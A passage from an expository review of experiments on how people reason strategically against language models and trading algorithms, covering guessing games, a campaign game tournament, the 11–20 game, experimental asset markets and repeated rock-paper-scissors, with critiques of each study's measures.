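(The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent, presumably because a few people made no more than 11 trips to any state.)

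The share at level 4 fell by about 6 percentage points, or a dozen people, between the first tournament and the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people hardly adjust to their opponents and treat language models much like human competitors. The plan that won the first two tournaments came fourth in the third, which fits this conclusion.

The level is a crude measure, however. Someone who puts 60 trips into one state and five into each of the others also counts as level 0, although her plan is far from an equal split. The share of the group at each level can stay the same even when individuals change, since one person may move up a level as another moves down. The entry form asked people whether they had changed their strategy for different opponents, but Dagaev and colleagues don't report how many said yes.

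### How the models did

People took all the top ten places in each tournament. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. Only 18.8 percent of the models' plans were at level 4, while 27.1 percent were at level 0. The models also relied heavily on a few convenient numbers, and 84.8 percent of their state totals ended in 0, 1 or 2.

Averages over all the models hide large differences between them. The models ranged from the leading systems of late 2025 to small ones that often broke the rules. In the third tournament, the published scores work out to an average of about 238 points for people and 175 for models, out of a possible 413. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all above the human average. The human winner scored 357.

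A person who read that she would face "several popular modern large language models" therefore knew little about how capable her opponents were. If she pictured the strongest ones, she would have been right to expect them to play well, but weaker models supplied most of the plans that came from models.

### Good reasons not to adjust

People who kept the same plan may still have considered their opponents. Only about a tenth of the plans in the second tournament came from language models, so even a person with firm opinions about the models had little reason to redesign her entry for them.

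In the third tournament, models made up half of the pool, but level 4 was still the best choice. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Dagaev and colleagues found that level-4 plans scored 34 more points than level-0 plans in the first tournament, 41 more in the second and 44 more in the third. No other level had a reliable advantage across the tournaments. A level-4 plan beats any equal split because it puts more trips into five of the nine states, so it already worked well against the models' most common mistake.

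Plans with seven or eight strong states won more states in the third tournament, averaging about 5.6 per match compared with 4.9 for level 4. But the rankings depended on matches won, regardless of margin, so a person who had predicted the models' plans perfectly could sensibly have entered the same level-4 plan three times.

The form also made it easy to repeat an answer. People filled in all three plans on consecutive pages, and each plan required nine numbers. The rewards for extra effort were modest. The best entrants received a popular science book signed by one of the researchers, and the overall winner was offered lunch with them. In terms of Alaoui and Penta's model, another round of thinking may not have been worth the effort.

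The sample was unusual as well. Dagaev and colleagues recruited volunteers through YouTube and their own social networks. Four fifths were men, the median age was 23, and more than half came from mathematics, computing or the natural sciences. Although the rules set a minimum age of 18, the youngest entrant reported being 10. People who follow game theorists online may also have encountered this kind of game before and already had a preferred strategy.

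### How the opponent is described

The two experiments also described the models differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes named both systems and called them advanced, while Dagaev and colleagues mentioned popular models in general. A larger experiment suggests that such details matter.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid against either another person or an AI agent for a prize worth 100 points. Both bidders pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. A player who has bid 95 against a bid of 100 loses 95 if she stops, but only 5 if she wins with a bid of 105. Her opponent then faces the same problem, so the bids can climb well past the value of the prize.

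Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people separately from whom those people actually faced, and they did so without deceiving anyone. Some participants knew exactly what kind of opponent they had, some knew only that it was one of two kinds, and some knew nothing. The researchers could then estimate the effect of a description while holding the opponent fixed:

| Description of a possible opponent | Change in the median final price |
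|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 points (p = 0.021) |
| An AI | −3.2 points (p = 0.28) |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 points (p = 0.93) |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 points (p = 0.013) |

People bid less when they thought they might face an optimising machine, but the word "AI" alone had no detectable effect. This fits well with the two experiments on language models, because students told that their opponents are advanced may expect strong play, while volunteers told that some plans come from popular models may not.

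The comparison is limited because these agents weren't language models and each pair played 30 rounds. The effects of the descriptions also varied between rounds without a clear pattern, so they may not apply to a single encounter. A low bid also doesn't measure strategic depth. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead, which may reflect competitiveness more than reasoning about the opponent.

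*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that a label alone made little difference. Groups of three people and one program played ten rounds of a game in which members contribute to a common fund. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but whether the program was labelled human or AI did not.

### Which explanation fits best?

The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is that the beauty contest has a known equilibrium at a single number and the campaign game doesn't. A student who decides that ChatGPT reasons perfectly can conclude that it will name 0 and she should too. Someone who decides the same about her opponent in the campaign game still doesn't know where to send her trips. Most of the change in the beauty contest came from students who switched to 0, and the campaign game has no equivalent move. People in both experiments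 might therefore have had the same high opinion of language models but could act on it only in the beauty contest.

Differences between the participants explain less. Among Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, the strongest reasoners seem to have reacted most to the models. The campaign volunteers were probably more interested in strategy than the average student, so on this evidence they should have adjusted more. Their weak incentives and the repetitive form better explain why they didn't. The wording of the descriptions may also have contributed, but each experiment used only one description and one game, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

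The 11–20 game could help separate these explanations. Like the campaign game, it has no equilibrium in a single choice, but a player who expects her opponent to take one more step can lower her own request by one. If people asked for less against a language model than against a person, a well-known equilibrium number couldn't explain the difference. Researchers would also need to vary the order of the opponents and ask people what they expected the model to request.

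Bargaining can also test whether people look further ahead against a model than against a person. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) designed a laboratory experiment in which people bargain over three rounds with either a person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings may go to another participant. Unlike the beauty contest and the campaign game, this design helps separate people's expectations about the agent's reasoning from indifference to its earnings.

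The models have also changed since Barak and Costa-Gomes's students played against them. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that language models choose numbers closer to the equilibrium than people do, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model's level depends on its size. A student who expected ChatGPT to choose 0 in 2024 was badly wrong, but the same expectation could be much closer for a newer model.

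## How deeply do language models reason in these games?

Whether a person overrates a language model depends on how the model plays. Models released since Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment play very differently from the two it tested, but their choices are as hard to interpret as people's.

A model that picks a low number in the beauty contest may be drawing on memory as well as reasoning, since its training text probably includes decades of writing about these games. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, hypothesizes that a model facing a famous game retrieves the known solution instead of working it out, but doesn't test this. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite two studies that fit the hypothesis. In one, models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated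 payoffs. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after the payoffs were changed in a way that moved the equilibrium. Unfamiliar games are therefore a better test of reasoning than the beauty contest.

### Guessing games

In 2025, Alekseenko and colleagues repeated classic beauty contests with language models in place of people. The models chose about 18 and people about 37, according to the summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Counting from 50, people took just under one step of reasoning and the models took between two and three. The gap is similar in two-person guessing games. Zhang and Sarkar cite replications by Kader and Lee in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, took about three steps and people fewer than two.

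Yet the models Alekseenko and colleagues tested missed the dominant strategy in the two-player beauty contest, as most people do, even though a player doesn't need to predict her opponent in this version. The models may have named low numbers in larger groups partly because they had learned what people usually write about that game.

Low numbers don't always win against people, either. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in the two-thirds game against records of people's play on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most, 17 percent of their sessions each, and Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol won only 10 percent, about the same as the far smaller Qwen3-4B, which won 9 percent.

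A win rate of 17 percent would be above average in a group of ten (10 percent) but below average in a group of five (20 percent). The ranking of the models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended reasoning, beat every newer GPT model in the test, which suggests that deeper reasoning isn't enough to win. The newer models may have done worse because they named numbers that were too low for human opponents. No tests of models released after Claude Opus 5 seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

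### Guesses against people and against AIs

A model that can reason deeply still has to judge how deeply its opponents will reason. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) tested whether models change their guesses when the other players are described differently. The 28 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each played the two-thirds game 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you", for 4,200 trials in total.

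In 21 of the models, the guesses depended clearly on the description:

| Opponents named in the prompt | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 |
| AI models "like you" | 0 | 3.7 |

Twelve of these models, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI. The seven models without a clear pattern were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a median of 50 whatever the prompt said about its opponents, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, had a median of 0.

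A guess of 20 would have been fairly close to the winning number in Nagel's groups. Many of these models guessed 0 when the prompt described the opponents as AIs, so a guess of 20 doesn't show that they can take only two steps. Against people, they chose as if they expected their opponents to stop early, much as a deep reasoner does in the cognitive hierarchy model.

Kim interprets the results as evidence of "self-awareness", defined as the capacity to adjust strategic reasoning to the type of opponent. By that definition, Agranov and colleagues' students showed self-awareness when they named lower numbers against graduate students than against random computers, although their choices reflected only an opinion about their opponents. The models' guesses likewise show only that they respond to the words "humans" and "AI" as if AIs reasoned more deeply, which is a much weaker finding than the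 "self-awareness" in the paper's title.

The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" comes closer to testing whether a model has a view of itself, but the models' medians differ by only 1.15 points on average, and 13 of the 21 models have the same median in both cases. Kim also counted a model as self-aware only if its median was no higher against models like itself than against other AIs, which excluded two Gemini 2.0 models. The finding that self-aware models rank themselves above other AIs therefore comes partly from how Kim selected them.

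### Do models have a fixed level?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a model reasons at a fixed level determined by its size. The experiment used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also varied the randomness of the models' answers, the precision of their stored parameters, their training and the wording of the prompt, for 360 combinations in all.

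Each model played a one-round beauty contest as one of 18 players. Larger models tended to name lower numbers, but only if we leave out two of the six sizes. Chance alone would put the remaining four in perfect order one time in 24, so this is weak evidence that a model's size determines its level. The model with 3 billion parameters named about 0.9 when its parameters were stored at low precision and 44.5 at a higher precision, so a number near 0 was not a sign of deep reasoning. The largest model named 44.44 almost every time, which counts as less than one step of reasoning.

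The largest model's answer also shows how much a level depends on the assumed starting point, because two rounds of elimination from the top of the scale lead to 44.44 too. The model may have done these two rounds and then named the upper limit instead of a best guess.

A single round can't show whether a model adapts, so the evidence comes from a different game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In an earlier experiment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount in all but one setting.

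These results suggest that the Qwen models did not work backwards from the end of the game or learn from it as people do. But contributions depend on willingness to cooperate as well as depth of reasoning. When the prompt stated what the other players would contribute, the largest model gave roughly half a token more for each extra token from them, much as people do. The draft cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round, so the fixed level of contributions may be a feature of smaller models.

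Kim's results don't directly contradict this, because Kim changed the description of the opponents before a single guess, while the Qwen experiment looked for changes over ten rounds. A model could adjust well to a description of its opponents and still learn little from play. But a fixed level of reasoning poorly describes the 21 models whose guesses changed with the description.

### The 11–20 game

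In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), Gao and colleagues had language models play the 11–20 game. They chose it partly because it is less well known than the beauty contest, so models are less likely to have memorised it, and partly because its rules are hard to misunderstand. Most of the models did not reproduce the distribution of human players' requests.

This is good evidence that models are poor substitutes for people in experiments, but it doesn't show whether they reason more or less deeply than people. A model that always asks for 18 matches the human distribution badly, even though asking for 18 takes two steps of reasoning, a very common level among people. A model that randomises exactly as the equilibrium requires would also match it badly.

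Zhang and Sarkar measured depth more directly in August 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on games in which each step of reasoning, up to nine or ten, leads to a different choice. In their version of the 11–20 game, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points. A player gains 24 more points for asking for exactly two less than the other, or 8 more for asking for exactly one less. Each step of reasoning therefore lowers the request by two, from 70 to 50 after ten steps.

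They also designed a version with five players in a ring, where the requests run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find the right answer by subtracting the same number at every step. The other two games were an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a demand game in which two players each ask for 1 to 20 points. If the requests total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80 percent of her request and the other gets nothing.

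In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model was given only 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the level from them. The table shows how often the models chose the answer one step above the opponent's level.

| Game | Level described: Sonnet 4.6 | Level described: other three models | Past choices only: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
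| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 88.5–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54% | 87.5–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 83.5–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they could follow far longer chains of reasoning than the three steps at which Arad and Rubinstein's students stopped. Even Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the right answer in more than 90 percent of trials in every game. It computed each best response correctly but tended to stop one step short when the chain was longer than four steps. This is evidence about the models' cognitive bounds, since the prompt specified the opponent's level. It doesn't show how many steps the models would take without being told that level, and no people took the same test.

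The low scores in the last column may overstate the models' weakness because of how answers were scored. Zhang and Sarkar's simulated opponents sometimes departed at random from the choice that fitted their level, and a good player should allow for that. For example, by Zhang and Sarkar's formula, an opponent in the demand game whose level implies asking for 16 does so only about 46 percent of the time and usually asks for less otherwise. Against this opponent, the answer scored as correct, 15, earns about 5.6 points on average, while 12 earns about 8.9. A model could therefore play this game well and still score close to zero, though the accuracy figures don't show whether the four models did so.

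The same problem affects the longest chain in the modified 11–20 game, where the opponent's level implies asking for 52 and the correct answer is 50. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. That request earns 70 points for certain, while a request for 50 earns about 68 on average, because the opponent asks for 52 only about 76 percent of the time. Asking for 70 therefore may not show a failure to take the tenth step.

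Zhang and Sarkar found that the models also sometimes reasoned too deeply. One step was enough against opponents who did not reason strategically, but the models often took several more, even when they had correctly described what the opponent would do.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can win consistently only by finding a pattern in her opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people from an earlier experiment. All of them played 300-round games against 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others searched the opponent's moves for patterns to exploit.

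Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule programs. They found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for simple programs that predict each player's moves. The programs for people and for the stronger models tracked the opponent differently. The program for people counted how often the opponent played each move, while the Gemini programs counted how often each move followed each other move. If an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order, each move appears a third of the time, so the first kind of count doesn't help predict the next move. The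 second kind does, because paper always follows rock.

Wang and colleagues describe this as deeper strategic behaviour, but it isn't deeper reasoning in the level-k sense. All the programs predict the opponent from its past moves, and none allows for an opponent who is also predicting the player. Wang and colleagues classify both people and models as level 1. They also caution that a program may predict someone's moves without describing how she chose them.

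Earlier models did less well. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and DeepSeek V3 and R1 against two simple programs. One repeated its move after losing, so a player who had just won could win again by repeating her own move. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this program, and the models finished 6.4 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 20 behind. Against the other program, the models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead and people 2.0 ahead.

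People tend to repeat a winning move anyway, so some may have beaten the first program out of habit. Still, a model that can reason at length may miss a pattern that a person exploits without much thought.

### When does a machine reason more deeply than a person?

It is reasonable to assume that a leading model from 2025 or 2026 can take more steps of reasoning than most people in a small game with clearly stated rules. The best evidence comes from the modified 11–20 games, which the models are unlikely to have memorised. The assumption is much less safe for small or older models, and people often don't know which model they are facing.

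A model's reasoning ability is also a poor guide to what it will choose. In a large beauty contest, most of the stronger models that Kim tested named about 20 when their prompt said they were playing people. A person who expects such a model to name 0 may be wrong even if the model can reason that far. In the 11–20 game, a model that can take ten steps of reasoning might stop at any of them, depending on how it predicts its opponent will play.

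In Dagaev and colleagues' campaign game, the strongest models finished behind the best people. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a strong model will probably detect a player's habits sooner than another person would, but there is little evidence that it reasons further ahead than a person about what the player expects it to do.

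## Do beliefs about machines change with experience?

The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study faced ChatGPT and Claude only once, so their choices show what they expected of the models before seeing them play. Experiments with many rounds show whether people revise their expectations after seeing what a machine does. Several of these experiments use artificial asset markets, in which traders watch prices form and some of the other traders may be algorithms.

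### Why a bubble depends on beliefs about others

In a bubble, the price of an asset rises well above its fundamental value, the income its owner can expect from it. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets that income, so everyone can work out the value. Suppose an asset pays 12 marks at the end of each of ten periods and is worthless after that. It is worth 120 marks in the first period, 108 in the second and 12 in the last.

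Working backwards gives the price that rational traders should pay. In period ten, nobody should pay more than 12. A buyer in period nine will collect 12 and can then resell for at most 12, so she should pay no more than 24, and so on back to 120 in the first period.

But if Ann expects the others to pay 150 in the second period, she can buy at 130 in the first, collect 12, resell at 150 and make 32 marks, even though she knows the asset is worth only 120. If she expects the others to keep to the fundamental value, she can resell for only 108, so she should pay at most 120. What she is willing to pay therefore depends on how far she thinks the others reason, as in Keynes's newspaper contest.

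Smith, Suchanek and Williams ran markets of this kind in 1988. Prices typically started below the fundamental value, rose above it and then crashed. The economists attributed this pattern to traders' uncertainty about each other. In *It is Not Just Confusion!*, Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2017) tried to measure how much of the mispricing this uncertainty explains. They cite two earlier experiments with different implications. Lei, Noussair and Plott banned resale, which removes any reason to speculate, and people still paid the wrong prices, so some of them must have misunderstood the asset or traded because they had nothing else to do. Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan trained all their traders thoroughly but told only some groups that everyone had been trained. Mispricing was much smaller in the groups that knew, while in the others it was as large as among untrained traders.

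### Trading with computers that know the value

Akiyama and colleagues recruited 173 students at the University of Tsukuba in 2013 and gave them the ten-period asset from the example. Seventy-two students traded in groups of six people. The other 101 each knew they were trading with five computers, which always bid and offered at the fundamental value.

The computers kept prices close to the fundamental value, so prices are weak evidence of what the students believed. The researchers therefore asked every student to forecast the prices in all the remaining periods, and paid a bonus for forecasts within 10 percent of the actual price. A student who faced the computers and understood the instructions should have forecast the fundamental value every time, so errors in that group must come from confusion. A student who faced five people could also miss because she expected the others to misprice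 the asset. The difference in errors between the two groups therefore measures doubt about other people.

The table shows how far the median student's first set of forecasts was from the fundamental value, on average over the ten periods. The students made these forecasts before seeing any prices.

| Students | Error when facing people | Error when facing computers | Share due to doubt about others |
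|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 marks | 21 marks | 46% |
| Perfect score on a reflection test | 38 marks | 12 marks | 68% |

The reflection test had trick questions like those Chen and colleagues used. Students with perfect scores did much better than the average student against computers, but no better against people. Many of these students probably understood the asset and expected the other traders not to. In an article for LSE Business Review, Hanaki calls this "rational exuberance", since a trader who doubts the others can look as confused as they are. Among students with lower scores, the type of opponent made no significant difference.

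The division between confusion and doubt is rough. Both groups of students had a table of fundamental values, but only those who faced computers knew that five of the six traders would use it, which nearly gave them the right forecast. Some of the gap may come from this hint. The result for perfect scorers also rests on only 69 students, and it falls just short of significance in one of the two tests that Akiyama and colleagues report (p = 0.009 and p = 0.054).

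Everyone played the ten-period market three times. Nearly 80 percent of the students who faced computers forecast the fundamental value exactly by the start of the second market, and about 90 percent did by the third, so most needed only one market to see that the computers traded as the instructions said.

In the human markets, prices also moved towards the fundamental value over the three rounds, and forecasts followed more slowly. Akiyama and colleagues believe that people adjusted their forecasts to the prices they had seen, much as Nagel's groups moved towards 0 without reasoning more deeply. The change therefore doesn't show that traders came to rate each other's reasoning more highly. What people learn this way may not last. In other experiments, large mispricing returned when new traders joined or the market changed.

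### When one trader may be an algorithm

People in real markets rarely know how an algorithm trades, because its owner keeps that secret. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) studied how people trade when they know only that an algorithm might be present. In Jena, 216 men, most of them students, traded in markets of six. The asset paid an average of 24 units per round for 15 rounds, so its fundamental value started at 360 units.

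An algorithm can affect prices through its own trades as well as through people's expectations of it. To isolate the expectations, Farjam and Kirchkamp needed people who thought they might be trading with an algorithm when they weren't, and they wanted to do this without lying. They used three treatments with 72 participants each:

| Treatment | Who traded | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|
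| A | Only people | They were in A |
| B | Only people | They were in B or C |
| C | People and one algorithm | They were in B or C |

The key comparison is between treatments A and B, because their markets differed only in what people expected. The experiment included treatment C so that the instructions for B would be true. Participants knew that another person would receive the algorithm's earnings, so indifference to a machine's payoff is unlikely to explain the results.

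Farjam and Kirchkamp wanted participants to have similar ideas about what a trading algorithm does, without imposing the researchers' own ideas. They first asked 12 people who had just traded in this kind of market how a computer would trade in it, and made a word cloud from the most common words. All 216 participants saw the cloud, including those who then learned that no algorithm would take part. In an earlier experiment, Grossklags and Schmidt found that prices stayed closer to the fundamental value when people knew about software traders, but they described the software only to the people who would face it, so the description itself could have caused the result.

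Bubbles were smaller when people thought an algorithm might be present. In the 2015 working paper, Farjam and Kirchkamp estimate the difference at about 30 percent of the average mispricing, with a 95 percent credible interval from 15 to 44 percent.

One explanation is that traders expected the algorithm to be more rational than a person and so saw less chance of reselling at an inflated price. Another is that they were calmer. Players of computer games get more excited when they play against people than against programs, and excitement makes bubbles larger. Farjam and Kirchkamp say they can only speculate about which is right. Price forecasts like those in Tsukuba would have helped distinguish the two, because a trader can be calmer without expecting different prices.

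The experiment also doesn't establish whether the effect wears off. Each group traded in two successive markets, but the main estimate doesn't separate the first from the second. Afterwards, 13 of the 72 participants in treatment B thought an algorithm had been active. Farjam and Kirchkamp take this as a sign that people were uncertain throughout. The other 59 were right that there had been none, but nobody had asked them earlier, so it isn't clear whether they worked this out by watching the market or had doubted from the start that an algorithm was active.

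Later experiments cast doubt on the effect itself. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, considered a spoofing algorithm, which places orders that mislead other traders, and a market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, used robots that exploit price differences between two markets. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, report that announcing that robots might be present did not change the quality of prices in either experiment. But Angerer and colleagues found that the actual trading of one type of robot, which offered trades for others to accept, brought prices closer to the fundamental value.

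Asparouhova and colleagues let participants choose trading robots and start, stop or replace them at will. According to the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, bubbles were as large and frequent as when people traded only by hand, and sudden crashes and surges appeared in the early periods. Traders had little reason to think a robot was more far-sighted than the participant who had chosen it. Traders can thus associate "algorithm" with discipline in one market and with trickery or another person's bad judgement in another, which may be why the results differ so much.

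### Learning from rewards and learning from beliefs

Prices combine the beliefs of many traders, so they are weak evidence of how any one trader learns. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition* (Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi) follows individuals through 100 rounds of a two-player game. In each round, both players choose between two options, then see what the other chose and what each choice earned.

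In equilibrium, each player randomly picks one option two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, and both players earn the same on average. The largest payoff, 100 points, comes from the option that Player 1 should choose more often and from the option that Player 2 should choose less often, so Player 2 has to resist the choice that looks best.

Players can learn in such a game by following rewards or by forming beliefs. A reward learner estimates what each option is worth and moves that estimate towards the latest payoff. For example, if she values an option at 40 and it pays 100, moving a fifth of the way raises her estimate to 52 and makes her more likely to choose that option again. As Player 2, she keeps returning to the tempting option, which her opponent can exploit.

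A belief learner estimates what her opponent will do and picks the best response. In the simplest version, which economists call fictitious play, she predicts his next choice from his past ones, roughly as Devaine and colleagues' 0-ToM program did. In a more sophisticated version, the influence model, she also accounts for how he reacts to her past choices, roughly as their 1-ToM program did.

Griessinger and colleagues first had programs play each other. When both were equally sophisticated, Player 1 won more points, and Player 2 needed a much more sophisticated program to win more. The same pattern appeared among 64 students in Lyon who played against each other. Player 2s chose the tempting option about half the time instead of a third, and only 15 percent of them beat their opponents. The influence model best described most of the students, and simpler rules fitted nearly a third. Fewer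 than 10 percent seemed to learn from rewards alone. Player 2s who learned more strategically lost by smaller margins, though they didn't earn significantly more in total.

In a further experiment, 76 students in Trento each played 100 rounds against a program that used fictitious play and 100 against one that used the influence model. The researchers told them that the algorithm was designed to adapt to their choices, whereas Devaine and colleagues' slot-machine players did not know this about their opponent. The students in Trento learned about as strategically as the students in Lyon who played against people. Among the more strategic Player 1s, learning was if anything more sophisticated against the programs, but this difference is only suggestive because the two samples came from different countries. Still, people evidently can think strategically about a machine when they know that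 it responds to them.

It is less clear whether the students noticed how sophisticated each program was. Player 1s won more points against the simpler program, but it is easier to beat even for someone who hasn't noticed that it is simple. The rules that best fitted each student's choices are better evidence. Between the two programs, 43 percent of Player 1s switched to a simpler or more sophisticated rule, compared with 16 percent of Player 2s (p = 0.026). Some of these changes will be noise, but noise alone should affect both roles about equally. So some players probably adjusted to the program, and their role affected whether they did. Player 2s may be too busy resisting the tempting option to learn much about their opponent.

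Griessinger and colleagues also gave the students in Lyon a set of one-shot games. How well a student reasoned in these games was not directly related to how strategically she learned over 100 rounds. A person's first choice against a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how she will play with experience.

### Will familiarity date today's evidence?

Clifton asked how attitudes towards artificial agents might change as people encounter intelligent machines in daily life, and what such changes would mean for behavioural evidence collected now. He was asking about credibility, or whether people believe a machine will keep its commitments, but the same concern applies to beliefs about how deeply a machine reasons. A student who expected perfect reasoning from ChatGPT in 2024 may have lowered her opinion of it after using it for a month, or raised it when a stronger model came out.

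None of the experiments above measured people's expectations of machines again months or years later. Among the market experiments, Grossklags and Schmidt in 2006 and Farjam and Kirchkamp in 2014 found that people traded closer to the fundamental value when they expected algorithms, but the later experiments did not find this. People may have got used to algorithms in the meantime, but the experiments also used different markets and different kinds of algorithm, and either could explain the change.

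Results should stay valid longer when the experimenter specifies how the computer plays, because participants don't need their own opinion of computers. Johnson and colleagues' bargaining results from 2002 are therefore probably still a good guide. When the instructions say only "AI" or name a product, as in the beauty contest against ChatGPT and Claude, participants have to rely on what they have heard and seen, so the results describe what people believed in a particular year.

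Familiarity may not make those beliefs more accurate, because accuracy depends on the feedback people get. The students in Tsukuba corrected their forecasts after one market because prices were plainly different from what they had predicted. Devaine and colleagues' slot-machine players also got feedback, but most never realised that the machines were responding to them. Everyday use of a chatbot seems closer to the slot-machine case. A user can tell whether an answer was helpful, but she rarely competes with the model, so she seldom finds out how many steps ahead it can reason. The company may also replace the model with a stronger one, and what she learned about the old one may not apply to it.

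Farjam and Kirchkamp's word cloud suggests an inexpensive way to track these beliefs. Each year, researchers could ask a new group how they expect an AI opponent to play, then have them play the same game against a person and against a program that never changes. The games against people would show whether play had changed in general or only against machines. Comparing heavy and light users of AI in a single year would be quicker, but heavy users probably differ from light users in ways that also affect their reasoning in games.

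## What does it cost to misjudge how deeply a machine reasons?

If people seldom find out how many steps ahead a machine reasons, many will keep misjudging it. The error doesn't always cost them anything. The students who overrated ChatGPT and Claude in the three-player beauty contest still won the full prize, but in the 11–20 game an error in either direction is costly.

Suppose Ann plays that game against a program that asks for 19 shekels, the level-1 request. Her earnings depend on the level she attributes to it:

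| Ann's view of the program | Request she expects | Her own request | Her earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (too low) | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Level 1 (correct) | 19 | 18 | 38 |
| Level 2 (too high) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Level 3 (too high) | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| No view, plays safe | – | 20 | 20 |

Underrating the program by one step costs her 19 shekels compared with a correct guess, and overrating it by two steps costs her 22. Nearly all of the loss is the missed bonus, so a small error costs almost as much as a large one.

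Ann's mistakes cost her only 1 to 4 shekels compared with asking for 20, which guarantees her 20 shekels. A guess can therefore be worthwhile even if she has little confidence in it. If she asks for 18, she gives up 2 shekels for a chance at 20 more. On average, this earns more than asking for 20 if she is right to think the program is more than 10 percent likely to ask for 19. Asking for 16 gives up 4 shekels, so the program must be more than 20 percent likely to ask for 17.

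### When a deeper opponent can exploit a player

A program that reasons one step further than Ann can predict her choice. If she asks for 19 shekels and the program asks for 18, the program collects 38 with the bonus. The experimenter pays that bonus, so Ann still gets her 19, though she could have earned 37 by asking for 17. Underrating an opponent is more dangerous in games where the opponent's gain is the player's loss.

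In hide and seek, for example, a seeker who tends to return to where she last found the hider will lose to any hider who notices. Devaine and colleagues found that people can lose to a learning program when they think it is a slot machine.

Over repeated rounds, a program can also steer a player's choices by shaping what she expects. Suppose Ann is the seeker, and the loser pays the winner $1 in each of the first three rounds and $20 in the fourth. Ann thinks the program repeats itself. The program hides behind the wall three times, which costs it at most $3, and then hides behind the tree while she looks behind the wall. If she had thought the program could plan, the easy wins might have made her suspicious.

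People can also lose money by misjudging a machine that has private information. Suppose Ann wants to buy a used car that is equally likely to be worth $10,000 or $4,000, and the seller's program has access to the true value. She offers $6,500 because she thinks the program accepts any offer above a fixed minimum. If she is right, she pays $6,500 for a car worth $7,000 on average. But if the program compares each offer with the true value, it will accept hers only if the car is worth $4,000, and she will lose $2,500.

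Underrating a machine does no harm when both sides benefit from the same outcome. If Ann and a program each earn $10 for choosing the same meeting place, she benefits when it predicts her choice. Underrating the machine also does no harm when she has a dominant option, such as choosing 0 in the two-player beauty contest, provided she recognizes that option as dominant.

### Betting on an opponent's mistake

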